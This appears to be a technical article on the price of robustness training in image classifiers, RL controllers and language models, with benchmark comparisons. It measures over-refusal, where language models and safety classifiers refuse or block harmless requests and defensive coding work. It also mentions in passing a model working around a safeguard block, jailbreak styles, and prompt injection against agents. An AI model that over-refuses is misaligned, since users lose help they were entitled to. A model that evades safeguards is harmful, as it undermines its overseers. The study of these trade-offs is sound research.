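# The Cost of Robustness Training in Classifiers, Controllers and Language Models

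## Robustness training in classifiers, controllers and language models

Robustness training prepares a machine-learning system for attacks and bad conditions. It minimises the system's error on the worst version of each example that an attacker or the environment could produce, whereas ordinary training minimises average error on typical examples. Researchers use it on image classifiers, which label pictures, and on controllers, which steer a robot, a vehicle or a player in a video game. Developers of language models use it to make a model refuse harmful requests even when a user disguises them. The training often makes a system worse at its ordinary job. The classifier mislabels more unaltered photographs, the controller earns less reward in normal conditions, and the language model refuses more harmless requests.

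Describing that loss requires measuring both natural and worst-case performance. Natural performance is how well a system does with no attack or disturbance, such as its accuracy on unaltered pictures, its reward in an undisturbed environment, or the usefulness of its answers to harmless requests. Worst-case performance is how well it does against the strongest attack or disturbance the test allows.

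### The common objective

Most of this training fits one formula. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, applied it to image classifiers and traced formulas of its type back to the statistician Abraham Wald:

min over θ of E [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here x is an input, y is its correct answer, and θ is the system's adjustable parameters. The loss L is a number that grows as the output gets worse. The perturbation set S contains every change δ that the attacker may make. For each example, the attacker picks the change in S that raises the loss most. E averages these worst losses over all examples, and training searches for the θ that makes the average smallest. If this average is close to zero, hardly any change in S fools the system, but changes outside S still might.

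The attacker need not be a person. For a robot, the maximum may stand for a gust of wind or a worn joint.

| | Image classifier | Controller | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | A picture | A stream of observations | A request, with any earlier conversation |
| Perturbation | Small changes to the pixels | False sensor readings, altered actions, altered physics | Rewording, role-play, translation, encoding, added text |
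| Loss | Error on the true label | Reward missed over a whole run | A harmful answer, or a refusal of a harmless request |
| Attacker | Anyone who can alter the picture first | A saboteur, a faulty sensor or rough conditions | A user who wants help that the developer forbids |

### Classifiers

For pictures, researchers usually define S by a single number ε, the maximum change allowed to any pixel value. If ε is a few steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255, the picture looks the same to a person, but the small changes add up. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, works through the simplest case, a classifier that multiplies each pixel by a weight and sums the results into a score. An attacker who moves every pixel by ε in the harmful direction shifts the score by ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values. Over thousands of pixels, that shift can outweigh the evidence for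 the right label.

Adversarial training uses such attacks during training. The usual attack, projected gradient descent, starts with a random allowed change to the picture. It then repeatedly computes how a small change in each pixel would affect the loss, shifts every pixel in the direction that raises the loss, and limits each pixel's total change to ε. The training algorithm then updates the network on the altered picture, paired with its original label.

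An attack of this sort finds a damaging perturbation, but not necessarily the most damaging one. Certified training instead uses a provable upper bound on the worst-case loss. In a common version, the algorithm goes through the network layer by layer and computes a lower and upper bound on the value of each unit for all pictures in S. If the lower bound on the correct label's score is higher than the upper bound on every other label's score, no attack in S can change the answer, and the proof of this is called a certificate. Training minimises a loss computed from these pessimistic scores. The true worst-case loss lies between the loss that known attacks cause and the loss that the proof cannot rule out. Zhao notes that a stronger attack may break a defence supported only by tests, while certificates are rigorous but often conservative. Randomized smoothing, another way to obtain a certificate,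 adds random noise to many copies of a picture and takes a vote among the classifier's answers, so the guarantee covers the result of the vote and not the original network.

### Controllers

Reinforcement learning trains a controller by trial and error. At each step the controller, which researchers call the agent, receives an observation of its environment, takes an action and collects a numerical reward. A policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action for each observation. The return is the sum of rewards over a run, usually with a discount, so that a reward t steps ahead counts γᵗ times its face value for some γ between 0 and 1. Ordinary training looks for the policy with the highest expected return. Schott, Delas and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training*, give the robust version, which in simplified form reads:

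max over π of min over φ in S of E [ return of policy π in the environment altered by φ ]

This is the classifier's objective with the signs reversed, because return is something to maximise.

An attack on observations changes the state the agent sees but not the true state. In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) give the example of a car that plans its route from a slightly wrong GPS position and hits a wall. They write B(s) for the set of false states that the attacker may show when the true state is s, such as every position within the sensor's margin of error.

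In an attack on actions, the agent sees correctly but something interferes with what it does. Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*, model this in two ways. In the first, an adversary's action replaces the agent's with some probability, like a sudden push. In the second, the adversary mixes a bounded amount of its own action into every move, like a constant force.

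An attack on dynamics changes the outcomes of an agent's actions, for example by making a robot heavier or the car in the next lane speed up. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) traces the study of uncertain dynamics to robust Markov decision processes, a framework from 2005 in which the agent plans against a set of possible transition rules. Attacks on dynamics overlap with attacks on actions. Tessler and colleagues observe that a heavier robot behaves much like one with an adversary pushing against it, and in their 2024 survey, Schott and colleagues count attacks on actions as altered dynamics.

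Engineers often train a second agent, the adversary, to attack the first. The standard method alternates between improving the first agent against the current adversary and improving the adversary against the current version of the first agent.

Controllers are harder to defend than classifiers because a wrong action affects every state that follows, while a wrong label on one image has no effect on the next. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Schott, Gherbi and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a narrow bridge. An agent on open ground can lose nearly all its sensor information and still recover, but the same loss on the bridge makes crossing virtually impossible, however long the agent trains. A single attack strength ε for the whole environment can therefore be too weak in some places and make the task virtually impossible in others.

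### Language models

A language model first learns to predict text, which does not by itself make it reliably refuse dangerous requests. In refusal training, developers fine-tune the model (train it further on a smaller, more selective set of examples) to decline harmful requests and answer the rest. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) names two common techniques. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. In Constitutional AI, a model judges answers against a list of written principles.

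Users look for prompts that get around a model's refusals, known as jailbreaks. A jailbreak may put the request in a story, translate it into a rare language or append a string of characters found by automated search. Adversarial training fine-tunes the model on such prompts, each paired with a refusal, and then the search for new ones resumes. Attacks are harder to compute for text than for images because words, unlike pixels, cannot be changed by tiny amounts, so the gradient does not lead directly to a more effective prompt. Some methods therefore perturb the model's internal numerical representations of the words and train it to refuse despite the perturbations, in the hope that it will also refuse actual jailbreak prompts.

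A developer can also leave the model unchanged and add a safety classifier, a separate model that scores each request, each answer or both for harmfulness. If the score exceeds a chosen threshold, the system blocks the exchange or diverts it, for example to a more restricted model. A stricter threshold stops more attacks but also more innocent users. Because screening does not change the main model's parameters, it cannot weaken the model's reasoning as further fine-tuning sometimes does, a loss that researchers call the safety tax. Screening can still cause over-refusal, in which the system declines, blocks or diverts harmless requests.

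### Steady outputs and sharp distinctions

Work on robust image classification assumes that no change in S alters what the picture shows. A cat with slightly different pixels is still a cat, so a robust classifier must give the same label as before. Much the same holds for a controller with tampered sensors. Zhang and colleagues proved that the strongest observation attack can reduce expected return by at most a constant times the largest difference between the agent's action probabilities in a true state and in any false state the attacker may show in its place. A policy that hardly changes its actions across B(s) therefore loses little. This reasoning applies less well to attacks on dynamics, where the agent may need to act differently to maintain its return.

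A refusing model faces another task. It must detect a harmful request in whatever words it arrives, and stay helpful on everything else. Part of this is steadiness too, because a request for a nerve agent is as dangerous in Welsh as in English. But there is no ε for meaning. Nobody can list all the rewordings that preserve a request, and one changed word can reverse the right answer, as when "kill a process" on a server becomes "kill a neighbour". The training objective accordingly needs two terms, which in schematic form are:

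E over harmful x [ max over disguises x′ of L_refuse(θ, x′) ] + λ · E over harmless x [ L_help(θ, x) ]

L_refuse is high when the model complies with a harmful request, L_help is high when it answers a harmless one badly or not at all, and λ sets their relative weight. A model that refuses everything minimizes L_refuse, so only L_help penalizes it. In classification, the worst-case loss alone penalizes the equivalent failure, because a classifier that gives every picture the same label is unaffected by perturbations but gets most labels wrong.

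Al Hasan and Biswas found almost no correlation, across 21 models, between how often a language model refused harmless requests and how often it complied with harmful ones. One of their over-refusing models, Llama-3-8B, declined to help a user set up a website for debatable content with a focus on free speech, a request that involves no attacker. Robustness training makes a classifier less accurate on ordinary examples of the pictures it has learned to classify under attack, whereas its side effect in a language model is largely the refusal of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

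### The price of robustness

Operations researchers called this loss "the price of robustness" before deep learning took off. In 2004, Dimitris Bertsimas and Melvyn Sim published *The Price of Robustness*, on linear planning problems with uncertain figures, such as costs or yields. A planner who assumes that every figure will take its worst value at once gets a plan that is safe but less valuable. Bertsimas and Sim's method lets the planner choose how many figures in each constraint may go wrong together and see how much the plan's value falls as that number rises.

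*On Computing and Pricing of Adjustable Robust Chemical Process Designs* (Schwientek, Teichert et al., 2025) defines the price of robustness as the performance that a robust design loses in the expected scenario because it hedges against all the others. The definition carries over to trained systems, where the price is the natural performance of a stated reference system minus that of the robust system. The reference is usually a system of the same design trained without considering attacks.

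The cost of robustness training is how much worse a system trained for robustness performs without an attack than one trained normally. This differs from the gap between a single system's scores with and without an attack, which can appear in any system. A classifier's error under attack is never lower than its ordinary error, because an attacker can always choose to change nothing. The cost of robustness training, however, can be zero or negative. Zhang and colleagues and Tessler and colleagues both found tasks on which policies trained for robustness also did better than normally trained ones with no attacker present.

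Adjusting a chemical plant to its operating conditions can avoid much of the cost of making it robust. Schwientek and colleagues designed a distillation column to separate methanol from methyl formate. It had to meet purity and equipment limits in 28 scenarios, which varied the load, the feed composition and the thermodynamic behaviour of the mixture. Among the more expensive columns, a robust one cost no more to run than one built only for expected conditions, once operators tuned the heating and reflux (the share of condensed vapour that flows back into the column) to those conditions. For cheaper columns, robustness did raise the running cost. In the researchers' calculations, columns whose settings had to stay fixed across all the scenarios used at least 0.261 kilowatt-hours of heat per kilogram in any conditions. Adjustable columns that withstood the same 28 scenarios needed at most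 0.205 in the expected scenario.

For an operator who can adjust the settings, the additional heat provides no protection. It is excess conservatism, meaning caution that a better system would avoid with no loss of worst-case performance.

The distinction can be shown on a chart where each system is a dot, with natural performance on the horizontal axis and worst-case performance on the vertical one. The trade-off frontier is the outer edge of what is possible, where raising one score means lowering the other. Suppose an ordinary classifier labels 95% of unaltered pictures correctly and none under attack, while a robust one manages 80% and 50%. The robust classifier is 15 points less accurate on unaltered pictures. If the best possible classifier with 50% under attack reaches 88% on unaltered pictures, then the frontier accounts for 7 of those points and the other 8 are excess conservatism.

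Researchers cannot observe the true frontier, so they estimate it from the systems they have, and even the best of these may fall well short of what is achievable. Al Hasan and Biswas plotted such an estimate for language models on one benchmark. Qwen-2.5-7B refused fewer harmless requests than Llama-3-8B and also complied with fewer harmful ones, which suggests that many of Llama's refusals of harmless requests were avoidable. However, the harmful requests came from a fixed collection, and a determined attacker might have got Qwen to comply with more harmful requests than Llama.

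Some adjustments, such as a larger ε or a stricter threshold on a safety classifier, only move a system along the frontier. In the reward-preserving method of Schott and colleagues, a number α between 0 and 1 sets the trade-off. The agent switches to a safer action roughly when the gain in worst-case return exceeds α/(1 − α) times the loss in ordinary return. At α = 0.75, a safer route must therefore gain three points in the worst case for each point it loses on a normal run. Removing excess conservatism instead moves a system towards the frontier, raising one score while the other stays the same.

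### Possible causes

Researchers have offered several explanations for the price, and more than one can hold for the same system.

- Guarding against disturbances that do not come costs something on every ordinary run, as in a gridworld where Schott and colleagues found that an agent planning for the worst avoided the path to its goal.
- An attacker may be able to make two situations look identical, and the system must then respond to both in the same way even if they call for different responses.
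- Training can attach a system to the wrong cues, so that it ignores useful features because an attacker could tamper with them, or refuses a harmless request because of one alarming word.
- The bound that certified training minimises may be loose, in which case the system gives up natural performance to guard against damage that no attack in S can do.
- Training can get stuck at a policy or a set of parameters well short of the best robust one.
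- Robust behaviour may take more data or a larger model than ordinary behaviour does, and Mądry and colleagues found that classifiers need significantly more capacity to withstand strong attacks than to label unaltered pictures.

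## How the lost usefulness is measured

Comparing these causes requires measuring the loss, and the result depends on which ordinary system is used as the reference. Papers on robust classifiers seldom include such a reference. They usually report accuracy on unaltered pictures and accuracy under attack, but both numbers describe the robust model. Bunzel (2026) points out in *VanillaBench* that if a robust model labels 84% of unaltered pictures correctly, readers cannot tell from that figure whether making the model robust lowered its accuracy by 2 points or 10.

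### Image classifiers

Bunzel took 186 adversarially trained models from RobustBench, a public leaderboard, and compared each one's accuracy on unaltered pictures with that of several ordinary models. RobustBench tests its models with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, and counts a picture as correct only if the model labels it correctly under all four. The score is an upper limit on worst-case accuracy.

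The models fall into four tracks. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, collections of tiny pictures in 10 and 100 classes, the attacker may change each pixel value by up to eight steps (ε = 8/255). On ImageNet, which has larger photographs in 1,000 classes, the limit is 4/255. A second CIFAR-10 track instead limits the overall size of the change, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes, to 0.5, which in practice weakens the attack.

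The table gives averages for each track. Its last two columns compare robust models with ordinary ones of the same architecture, meaning the same arrangement of layers.

| Track | Robust models | Accuracy on unaltered pictures | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Points below best ordinary model | Points below median ordinary model | Points below same or similar architecture | Points below exactly the same architecture |
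|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 12.0 | 11.4 | 7.6 | 7.9 (41 models) |
| CIFAR-10, overall size 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 76.4% | 7.7 | 7.1 | 3.5 | 4.0 (9 models) |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 29.5 | 24.3 | 17.5 | 14.0 (10 models) |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 17.9 | 9.5 | 8.5 | 8.5 (30 models) |

(These numbers come from Bunzel's tables. Some of the figure captions contradict them, including one that has no CIFAR-10 model above 64% on unaltered pictures.)

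On CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255, robustness therefore lowers accuracy by 12.0 points when measured against the best ordinary model and by 7.6 points when measured against an ordinary model of the same or a similar architecture. The 4.4-point difference arises because researchers tend to apply adversarial training to networks that would be less accurate than the best ordinary model even without it. On ImageNet, using the median ordinary model instead of the best nearly halves the gap, partly because the ordinary models include some that learned from one or a few examples, with accuracy as low as 38.1%. Bunzel also compared each robust model with the best ordinary model available in the year the robust model appeared. This changed almost nothing, since ordinary models had already reached 99.5% on CIFAR-10 by 2020.

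The right reference depends on the decision. A company that would otherwise deploy the best model on the market gives up the larger amount. Someone who wants to know the effect of adversarial training on a network needs the architecture-matched figure, ideally with the same data and training recipe for both networks.

Bunzel's matches fall somewhat short of that ideal. Of the 184 robust models with a match, 94 have only a proxy, a related network used because nobody has published an ordinary accuracy for the exact one. The widely used WideResNet-70-16, for instance, is assigned the 95.34% CIFAR-10 accuracy of the much smaller WideResNet-40-8. If the larger network would do better than that with ordinary training, the comparison understates the lost accuracy. One robust WideResNet-70-16 on the weaker CIFAR-10 track scores 0.17 points higher than its proxy, which is poor evidence that robustness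 training didn't reduce its accuracy. Differences in training also favor the robust models. About a quarter of those on the main CIFAR-10 track were trained on extra data, and for ImageNet Bunzel took ordinary accuracies from the original training recipes even where improved ones exist.

On CIFAR-100, by contrast, the comparison probably overstates the loss. For the most robust model on that track, another WideResNet-70-16, Bunzel reports 75.13% on unaltered pictures and a gap of 20.21 points, which implies a reference score of 95.34%. That is exactly the stand-in's score on CIFAR-10, and it is hardly credible for CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes and on which an ordinary WideResNet-28-10 reaches 80.75%. A CIFAR-10 score seems to have entered the CIFAR-100 comparison by mistake, so the 14.0 points for exact matches are probably closer to the truth than the 17.5 for all matches, although they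 are based on only ten models.

The most robust models lose less accuracy on unaltered images than the average robust model. On the main CIFAR-10 track, the ten models with the highest scores under AutoAttack trail the best ordinary model by 5.9 points on average, about half the gap for all 98. A less robust model that loses 12 points therefore loses more than its level of robustness requires, at least if its developers could have used the larger networks and extra data that the top models used.

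### Controllers

For a controller, the lost usefulness is the difference in natural return, meaning return without any disturbance, between the robust policy and the reference policy. Both policies should be trained with the same learning algorithm, in the same simulator and for the same number of steps. Reinforcement learning runs that differ only in their random seed can produce very different policies, so a difference between one robust run and one ordinary run may be due to chance.

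Worst-case performance is harder to measure. Researchers usually run several attacks, such as random noise on the sensors, false readings computed from the policy's own gradients, and an adversary trained against the finished policy. The lowest return across these attacks is the figure that matters, because most of them are weak and can keep the average high.

A common shortcut combines the two returns into one number, the relative degradation:

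(natural return − return under attack) / natural return

Ranking policies by percentage degradation can put the worse one first. Suppose one walking robot scores 5,000 points on an undisturbed run and 2,500 under the worst attack in the suite, a degradation of 50%. Another scores 1,000 and 900, a degradation of only 10%, because it barely moves and so has few points to lose. The first robot still scores more than twice as much under attack as the second does undisturbed.

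The ratio also depends on what level of performance the task's designer chose to score as zero. Giving each robot one extra point per step over a run of 1,000 steps would not change how either behaves, but it would lower the first robot's degradation from 50% to 42% and the second's from 10% to 5%. In games and control tasks where returns can be negative, the ratio may become extremely large or change sign.

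A more stable scale sets a random policy's return at 0 and the reference policy's natural return at 1:

(return − random policy's return) / (reference policy's natural return − random policy's return)

If a random policy's 500 points count as 0 and a reference's 5,500 points count as 1, the first robot scores 0.90 undisturbed and 0.40 under attack, and the second scores 0.10 and 0.08. Undisturbed, the first robot therefore falls 0.10 short of the reference and the second falls 0.90 short. This fits what an observer would see, since the first robot walks and the second hardly does. Reporting natural return and return under attack separately on a scale like this avoids the problem that the ratio creates.

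### Refusal benchmarks for language models

For language models, the natural-performance test is usually a set of harmless requests that a model might wrongly refuse. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 handwritten requests of this kind, 25 for each of ten types. Each superficially resembles a dangerous request. Some contain a word with two meanings, such as a question about where to buy a can of coke. Others set the violence in a video game, ask about a historical atrocity, or request the private details of a fictional character. Another 200 requests are minimally edited, unsafe versions of the safe ones, used to detect models that score well on the safe requests by answering everything.

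Röttger and colleagues read all the responses and sorted them into full compliance, full refusal and partial refusal, in which a model objects but partly answers. They tested two of the models with and without a system prompt that emphasized safety. A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that a developer places before the user's message.

| Model | Safe requests: full refusal | Safe requests: partial refusal | Unsafe requests: full refusal | Unsafe requests: partial refusal |
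|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B, with its original system prompt | 38% | 21.6% | 99.5% | 0.5% |
| Llama 2 70B, no system prompt | 14% | 15.6% | 97.5% | 2.5% |
| Mistral 7B, with a safety system prompt | 9.6% | 9.2% | 87.5% | 9% |
| Mistral 7B, no system prompt | 0.8% | 0.8% | 23.5% | 12.5% |
| GPT-4 | 6.4% | 2% | 97.5% | 2% |

These pairs give an unusually clean comparison because the model's parameters are identical and only the instructions differ. Mistral's safety prompt raised full refusals by 64 points on unsafe requests and about 9 points on safe ones. Llama's prompt added little safety, raising full refusals by 2 points on unsafe requests and 24 points on safe ones. Even without the prompt, Llama never fully complied with an unsafe request.

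That looks like excess conservatism, but XSTest's unsafe requests are undisguised, and a prompt that doesn't help against them might still help against disguised ones. Röttger and colleagues make a similar point, noting that it may be worth refusing violent requests set in fiction to prevent simple jailbreaks.

The overall rates also don't show which requests a model refuses. GPT-4 fully refused 16 of the 250 safe requests, and 13 of those 16 asked for private information about fictional characters, such as James Bond's social security number. Röttger and colleagues regard such questions as contrived and unlikely to come from real users. A model that refused 16 everyday requests, such as how to kill a Python process, would get the same score but be much more annoying to use.

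Hand-written tests stay small, so *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) automated the writing. A language model with few safety restrictions wrote harmful requests in ten categories, including violence, privacy and self-harm, then rewrote each as five harmless requests likely to provoke a refusal. For example, a question about breaking into a house might become a request for help from someone who has lost their own house keys. Three other language models voted on whether each rewritten request was safe. This produced 80,000 harmless requests. The benchmark also includes a hard subset of about 1,000 that at least three leading models had refused, and a separate set of 600 harmful requests. Cui and colleagues tested 32 models from eight families.

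| Model | Refused, full set | Refused, hard subset | Harmful requests accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 9.0% | 91.0% | 1.9% |
| Llama 2 70B | 13.9% | 96.0% | 0.3% |
| Llama 3 70B | 2.2% | 37.7% | 21.3% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, early version (0301) | 34.7% | 57.4% | 5.3% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, later version (0125) | 0.9% | 12.7% | 37.9% |
| Mistral Large | 1.4% | 9.7% | 27.2% |

Claude 3 Opus refused one request in eleven on the full set and ten in eleven on the hard subset. The second figure is high largely because Claude 3 Opus was among the models whose refusals were used to choose the subset. This selection can even reverse a ranking. Llama 2 70B, whose refusals were also used, refused fewer requests than the smaller Llama 2 7B on the full set (13.9% against 16.5%) but more on the hard subset (96.0% against 87.4%). Cui and colleagues suspect that the way they built the subset caused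 the reversal.

A refusal rate means little alone, because the results on harmless requests can improve greatly while the model also accepts more harmful ones. Between the two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, over-refusal on the full set nearly disappeared, but the share of harmful requests that the model accepted rose sevenfold.

Across all 32 models, Cui and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.89 between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones, and concluded that most models trade helpfulness for safety. Al Hasan and Biswas audited open models and found almost no correlation between over-refusal and harmful compliance, which seems to contradict this. They used four sets of prompts, including XSTest and OR-Bench, and had two language models grade about 7.1 million responses as refusals, safe answers or unsafe answers.

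Much of the disagreement comes from one model, Airavata, a small model from India that refused 40.7% of OR-Bench's harmless requests and still gave unsafe answers to 11.7% of the harmful ones. No other model in the audit refused more than about 11% of the harmless requests, so Airavata has a large influence on the correlation. Without it, the published OR-Bench rates for the remaining 21 models give a correlation of about −0.38. (The audit's main table lists 22 models, though its text counts 21.) In this sample, models that refuse more have a moderate tendency to comply less with harmful requests, but the sample is too small to establish this firmly. The exceptions matter at least as much as the tendency. Airavata did badly on both measures, while Qwen-2.5-7B refused only 0.8% of the harmless requests and complied with 0.16% of the harmful ones.

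Studies also identify refusals in different ways. On the same 80,000 OR-Bench requests, Cui and colleagues, who searched the responses for stock phrases of refusal, measured refusal rates of 6.8% for Llama-3-8B and 4.4% for Qwen-1.5-7B. Al Hasan and Biswas, who used a language model as judge, measured 11.1% and 0.85%. The choice of method may explain part of the difference. Röttger and colleagues found that phrase-matching wrongly counted GPT-4's reply to a question about a dead hamster as a refusal because the reply began with an expression of sympathy.

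Harmful compliance is harder still to grade. The two judges in the audit agreed closely on which harmless requests a model had refused (a correlation of 0.99 across models and benchmarks) but much less on unsafe answers (0.36). On a set of hate-speech prompts, one judge put Llama-3.1-8B's harmful compliance at 0.11% and the other put it at 1.12%, mostly because they treated half-answers and answers with disclaimers differently. A claim that two models have equal worst-case performance may therefore depend on which judge graded the answers.

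In any case, testing a model with a fixed list of harmful requests is like trying one mild attack on an image classifier.

### From benchmarks to real use

None of these rates shows how often a model refuses ordinary users. The authors wrote or selected the requests to provoke refusals, and Cui and colleagues note that a random sample of natural requests yields very few. The rate in real use is a weighted sum:

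sum over kinds of request of (share of traffic × refusal rate on that kind)

A benchmark estimates how often a model refuses one unusual kind of harmless request, but does not measure how common that kind is in actual use. Suppose a model refuses 9% of requests like those in OR-Bench and 0.01% of all other harmless requests. If one harmless request in 200 is of the OR-Bench kind, the model refuses about 0.055% of harmless requests overall. At a hospital or a computer-security firm, where perhaps one in ten is of that kind because it mentions drugs, wounds or malware, the same model refuses about 0.9%, more than 16 times the rate.

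Developers can count refusals in their own traffic, but the counts need interpreting. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it said that the model's safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, sometimes on harmless requests. When triggered, the safeguards pass the query to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8. The 5% includes sessions in which the safeguards rightly caught dangerous requests, so it is only an upper limit on the share of sessions with a false alarm. It is also not a share of requests, since one session may contain many.

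Developers publish further results in system cards, which are safety reports for new models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports tests on plainly harmful requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages. Fable 5.1 avoided facilitating harm in 94.67% of cases without a system prompt and in 99.53% with the system prompt from Anthropic's consumer app. Claude Opus 5 did better than Fable 5.1 without a system prompt (96.34%) but worse with the app's prompt (98.54%).

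Anthropic describes over-refusal as rare on harmless requests about sensitive topics. Measuring the system prompt's effect on usefulness would require refusal rates on harmless requests both with and without it, as Röttger and colleagues measured for Llama and Mistral. Anthropic also ran these tests without the classifiers that screen Fable 5.1 in production, so the results don't include the usefulness lost when a classifier diverts a user's harmless question.

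Comparing Fable with Mythos measures that loss. The two have identical parameters, but Fable, which anyone may use, has stricter safeguards in biology and cybersecurity than Mythos, which Anthropic restricts to vetted users. Differences in architecture or training therefore cannot explain a gap between them, which makes the comparison a very clean reference. According to *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, by the software blogger paddo (2026), Anthropic's own results show Fable 5.1 scoring 5.1 points lower than Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that a model carries out through a computer's command line. The cybersecurity safeguards had intervened on tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the same arrangement for the November successors, which allows the same comparison.

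Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 can be compared at nearly equal worst-case performance. In one of Anthropic's tests, an attacking model gets 400 calls to the safeguarded model, is told when the safeguards block it, and can go back to an earlier point and try again. It succeeds only if it completes a concrete task, such as encrypting a victim's files. Anthropic found Fable 5.1 about as robust as Fable 5 against this attacker, but Fable 5.1's classifiers blocked significantly less defensive coding work, such as patching known flaws. Some of Fable 5's blocks were therefore probably avoidable. But Anthropic had also revised its policy on what to block, so some of the improvement may not come from classifiers being better at telling attack from defence.

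### Agents and long tasks

False refusals do more damage when a model works as an agent, taking many steps on its own to finish one task. If each step has a probability q of a false refusal, independently of the others, the chance that at least one interrupts a task of n steps is:

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If a model has a 1% chance of wrongly refusing at each step, independent of the other steps, false refusals will interrupt 39.5% of 50-step tasks and over 99% of 500-step tasks. Keeping interruptions below 5% of 50-step tasks requires a false-refusal rate of about 0.1% per step.

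Refusals in real tasks are not independent, because a file name that triggers a classifier at step 3 is still there at step 4. With the same average of 1% per step, the share of 50-step tasks interrupted could be as low as 1%, if the affected tasks trigger a refusal at every step, or as high as 50%, if no task triggers more than one. An interrupted task may still continue, if the agent rephrases or a weaker model takes over. Working around a block is itself a safety problem, though, and Anthropic's monitoring found rare cases of Mythos 5.1 doing so.

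Small benchmarks cannot measure refusal rates this low. If a model refuses none of n harmless requests, its true refusal rate on requests of that kind could still be as high as roughly 3/n, at the usual 95% confidence level. A model that answers all 250 of XSTest's safe requests could therefore have a refusal rate of 1.2%, enough to interrupt 45% of 50-step tasks. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 requests in a row without a refusal, and those requests should come from the agent's actual work.

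Agents also face prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page, email or file that the agent will read. Defences include filters that screen incoming text and limits on the tools that the agent may use. Either can make the agent less useful when there is no attack, for example if a filter removes a harmless email that contains the words "please forward this". To measure this loss, evaluators run the same tasks with nothing injected, once with the defence on and once with it off, and compare how many the agent completes. AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents that handle email, banking and travel bookings, calls the completion rate without an attack "benign utility". Refusal counts alone would miss much of the loss, because an agent that never saw the email gets the task wrong without refusing anything.

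A defence against one attack can weaken a system against another. Paddo notes that in at least one of Anthropic's attack tests, every successful attack on Fable 5.1 was against the weaker model that takes over when a safeguard triggers. The safeguard that stops a user from misusing the model can thus move the task to a model that outsiders can hijack more easily. A single worst-case score for such a system would depend on which attacker the tester considered.

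### A procedure for all three

The same measurements work for classifiers, controllers and language models if each has a suitable reference for comparison and a setting that trades natural performance against worst-case performance.

| | Image classifier | Controller | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | Same network, data and recipe, trained without attacks | Same algorithm, simulator and training steps, trained without an adversary | Same model without the safeguard or the refusal training |
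| Natural performance | Accuracy on unaltered pictures | Average return without disturbance | Good answers to a sample of real harmless requests, or tasks completed |
| Worst-case performance | Accuracy under the strongest known attacks, or a certified bound | Lowest return over a suite of attacks | Resistance to an attacker who adapts to the model |
| Setting to adjust | ε during training | Strength of the adversary during training | Threshold of the safety classifier, or weight on helpfulness |

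Two robust systems usually differ in both natural and worst-case performance, so their natural scores alone do not show which method is better. One may be more useful only because it is less robust. Researchers can account for this by adjusting the setting in the last row until both systems reach the same worst-case score, then comparing their natural performance. This is easy for a safety classifier, because changing the threshold requires no retraining. Other classifiers and controllers need a new training run for each setting, so researchers often have results for only a few settings.

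If no system has exactly the required worst-case score, a straight line between two systems with known scores can be used to estimate the natural accuracy at that score. If an operator tosses a coin for each picture to choose between two classifiers, natural accuracy is the average of the two. Worst-case accuracy is at least the average, because the attacker has to choose a single perturbation, which can't harm either classifier more than that classifier's own worst case. The operator can therefore achieve every point on the line by weighting the coin. The argument fails for a language model whose attackers can retry. If the more permissive of two models answers half the requests, someone who sends the same jailbreak ten times has a 99.9% chance of reaching it at least once, so the mixture is hardly safer than the permissive model alone.

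The gap in natural score between a system and the best known frontier is an estimate of the system's excess conservatism. The average model on the main CIFAR-10 track classifies 87.5% of unaltered pictures correctly, and 53.4% under AutoAttack. The most robust model, a WideResNet-94-16, scores 93.6% and 75.3%. Because it is better on both measures, at least 6.1 of the 12.0 points of accuracy on unaltered pictures between the average robust model and the best ordinary one are avoidable for anyone able to train a similar network. For a small network that has to run on a phone, the relevant frontier is other small networks, so the avoidable loss may be smaller.

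The remaining 5.9-point loss may be partly avoidable. The leader withstands far more attacks than the average model, and a system that reached only 53.4% under attack might well have a natural score above 93.6%. Each better system moves the known frontier outwards and shows that more of the loss is avoidable, while a new attack that breaks the leader moves the frontier back.

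## Guarding against disturbances that do not occur

A controller can lose natural performance even with perfect observations, an exact model of its surroundings and the best policy for the worst case. The best action depends on what may happen next, so a controller that prepares for the worst acts differently from one that prepares for average conditions, even when no disturbance occurs. A ship that carries extra ballast in case of storms burns more fuel in calm weather too. This loss is clearest in control theory, because for simple systems engineers can compute both the best ordinary controller and the best worst-case controller exactly.

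### Average noise and worst-case disturbance

Linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) control minimises average cost, where the cost of each step is a weighted sum of the squared deviation from a target and the squared control effort. It assumes that the system's state changes linearly and that random disturbances and measurement errors follow a bell curve. The optimal controller uses a Kalman filter to estimate the state from all past measurements, then multiplies that estimate by a fixed matrix to get its action. If the controller can measure the state exactly, it needs only the multiplication, and the problem is called linear-quadratic regulation (LQR).

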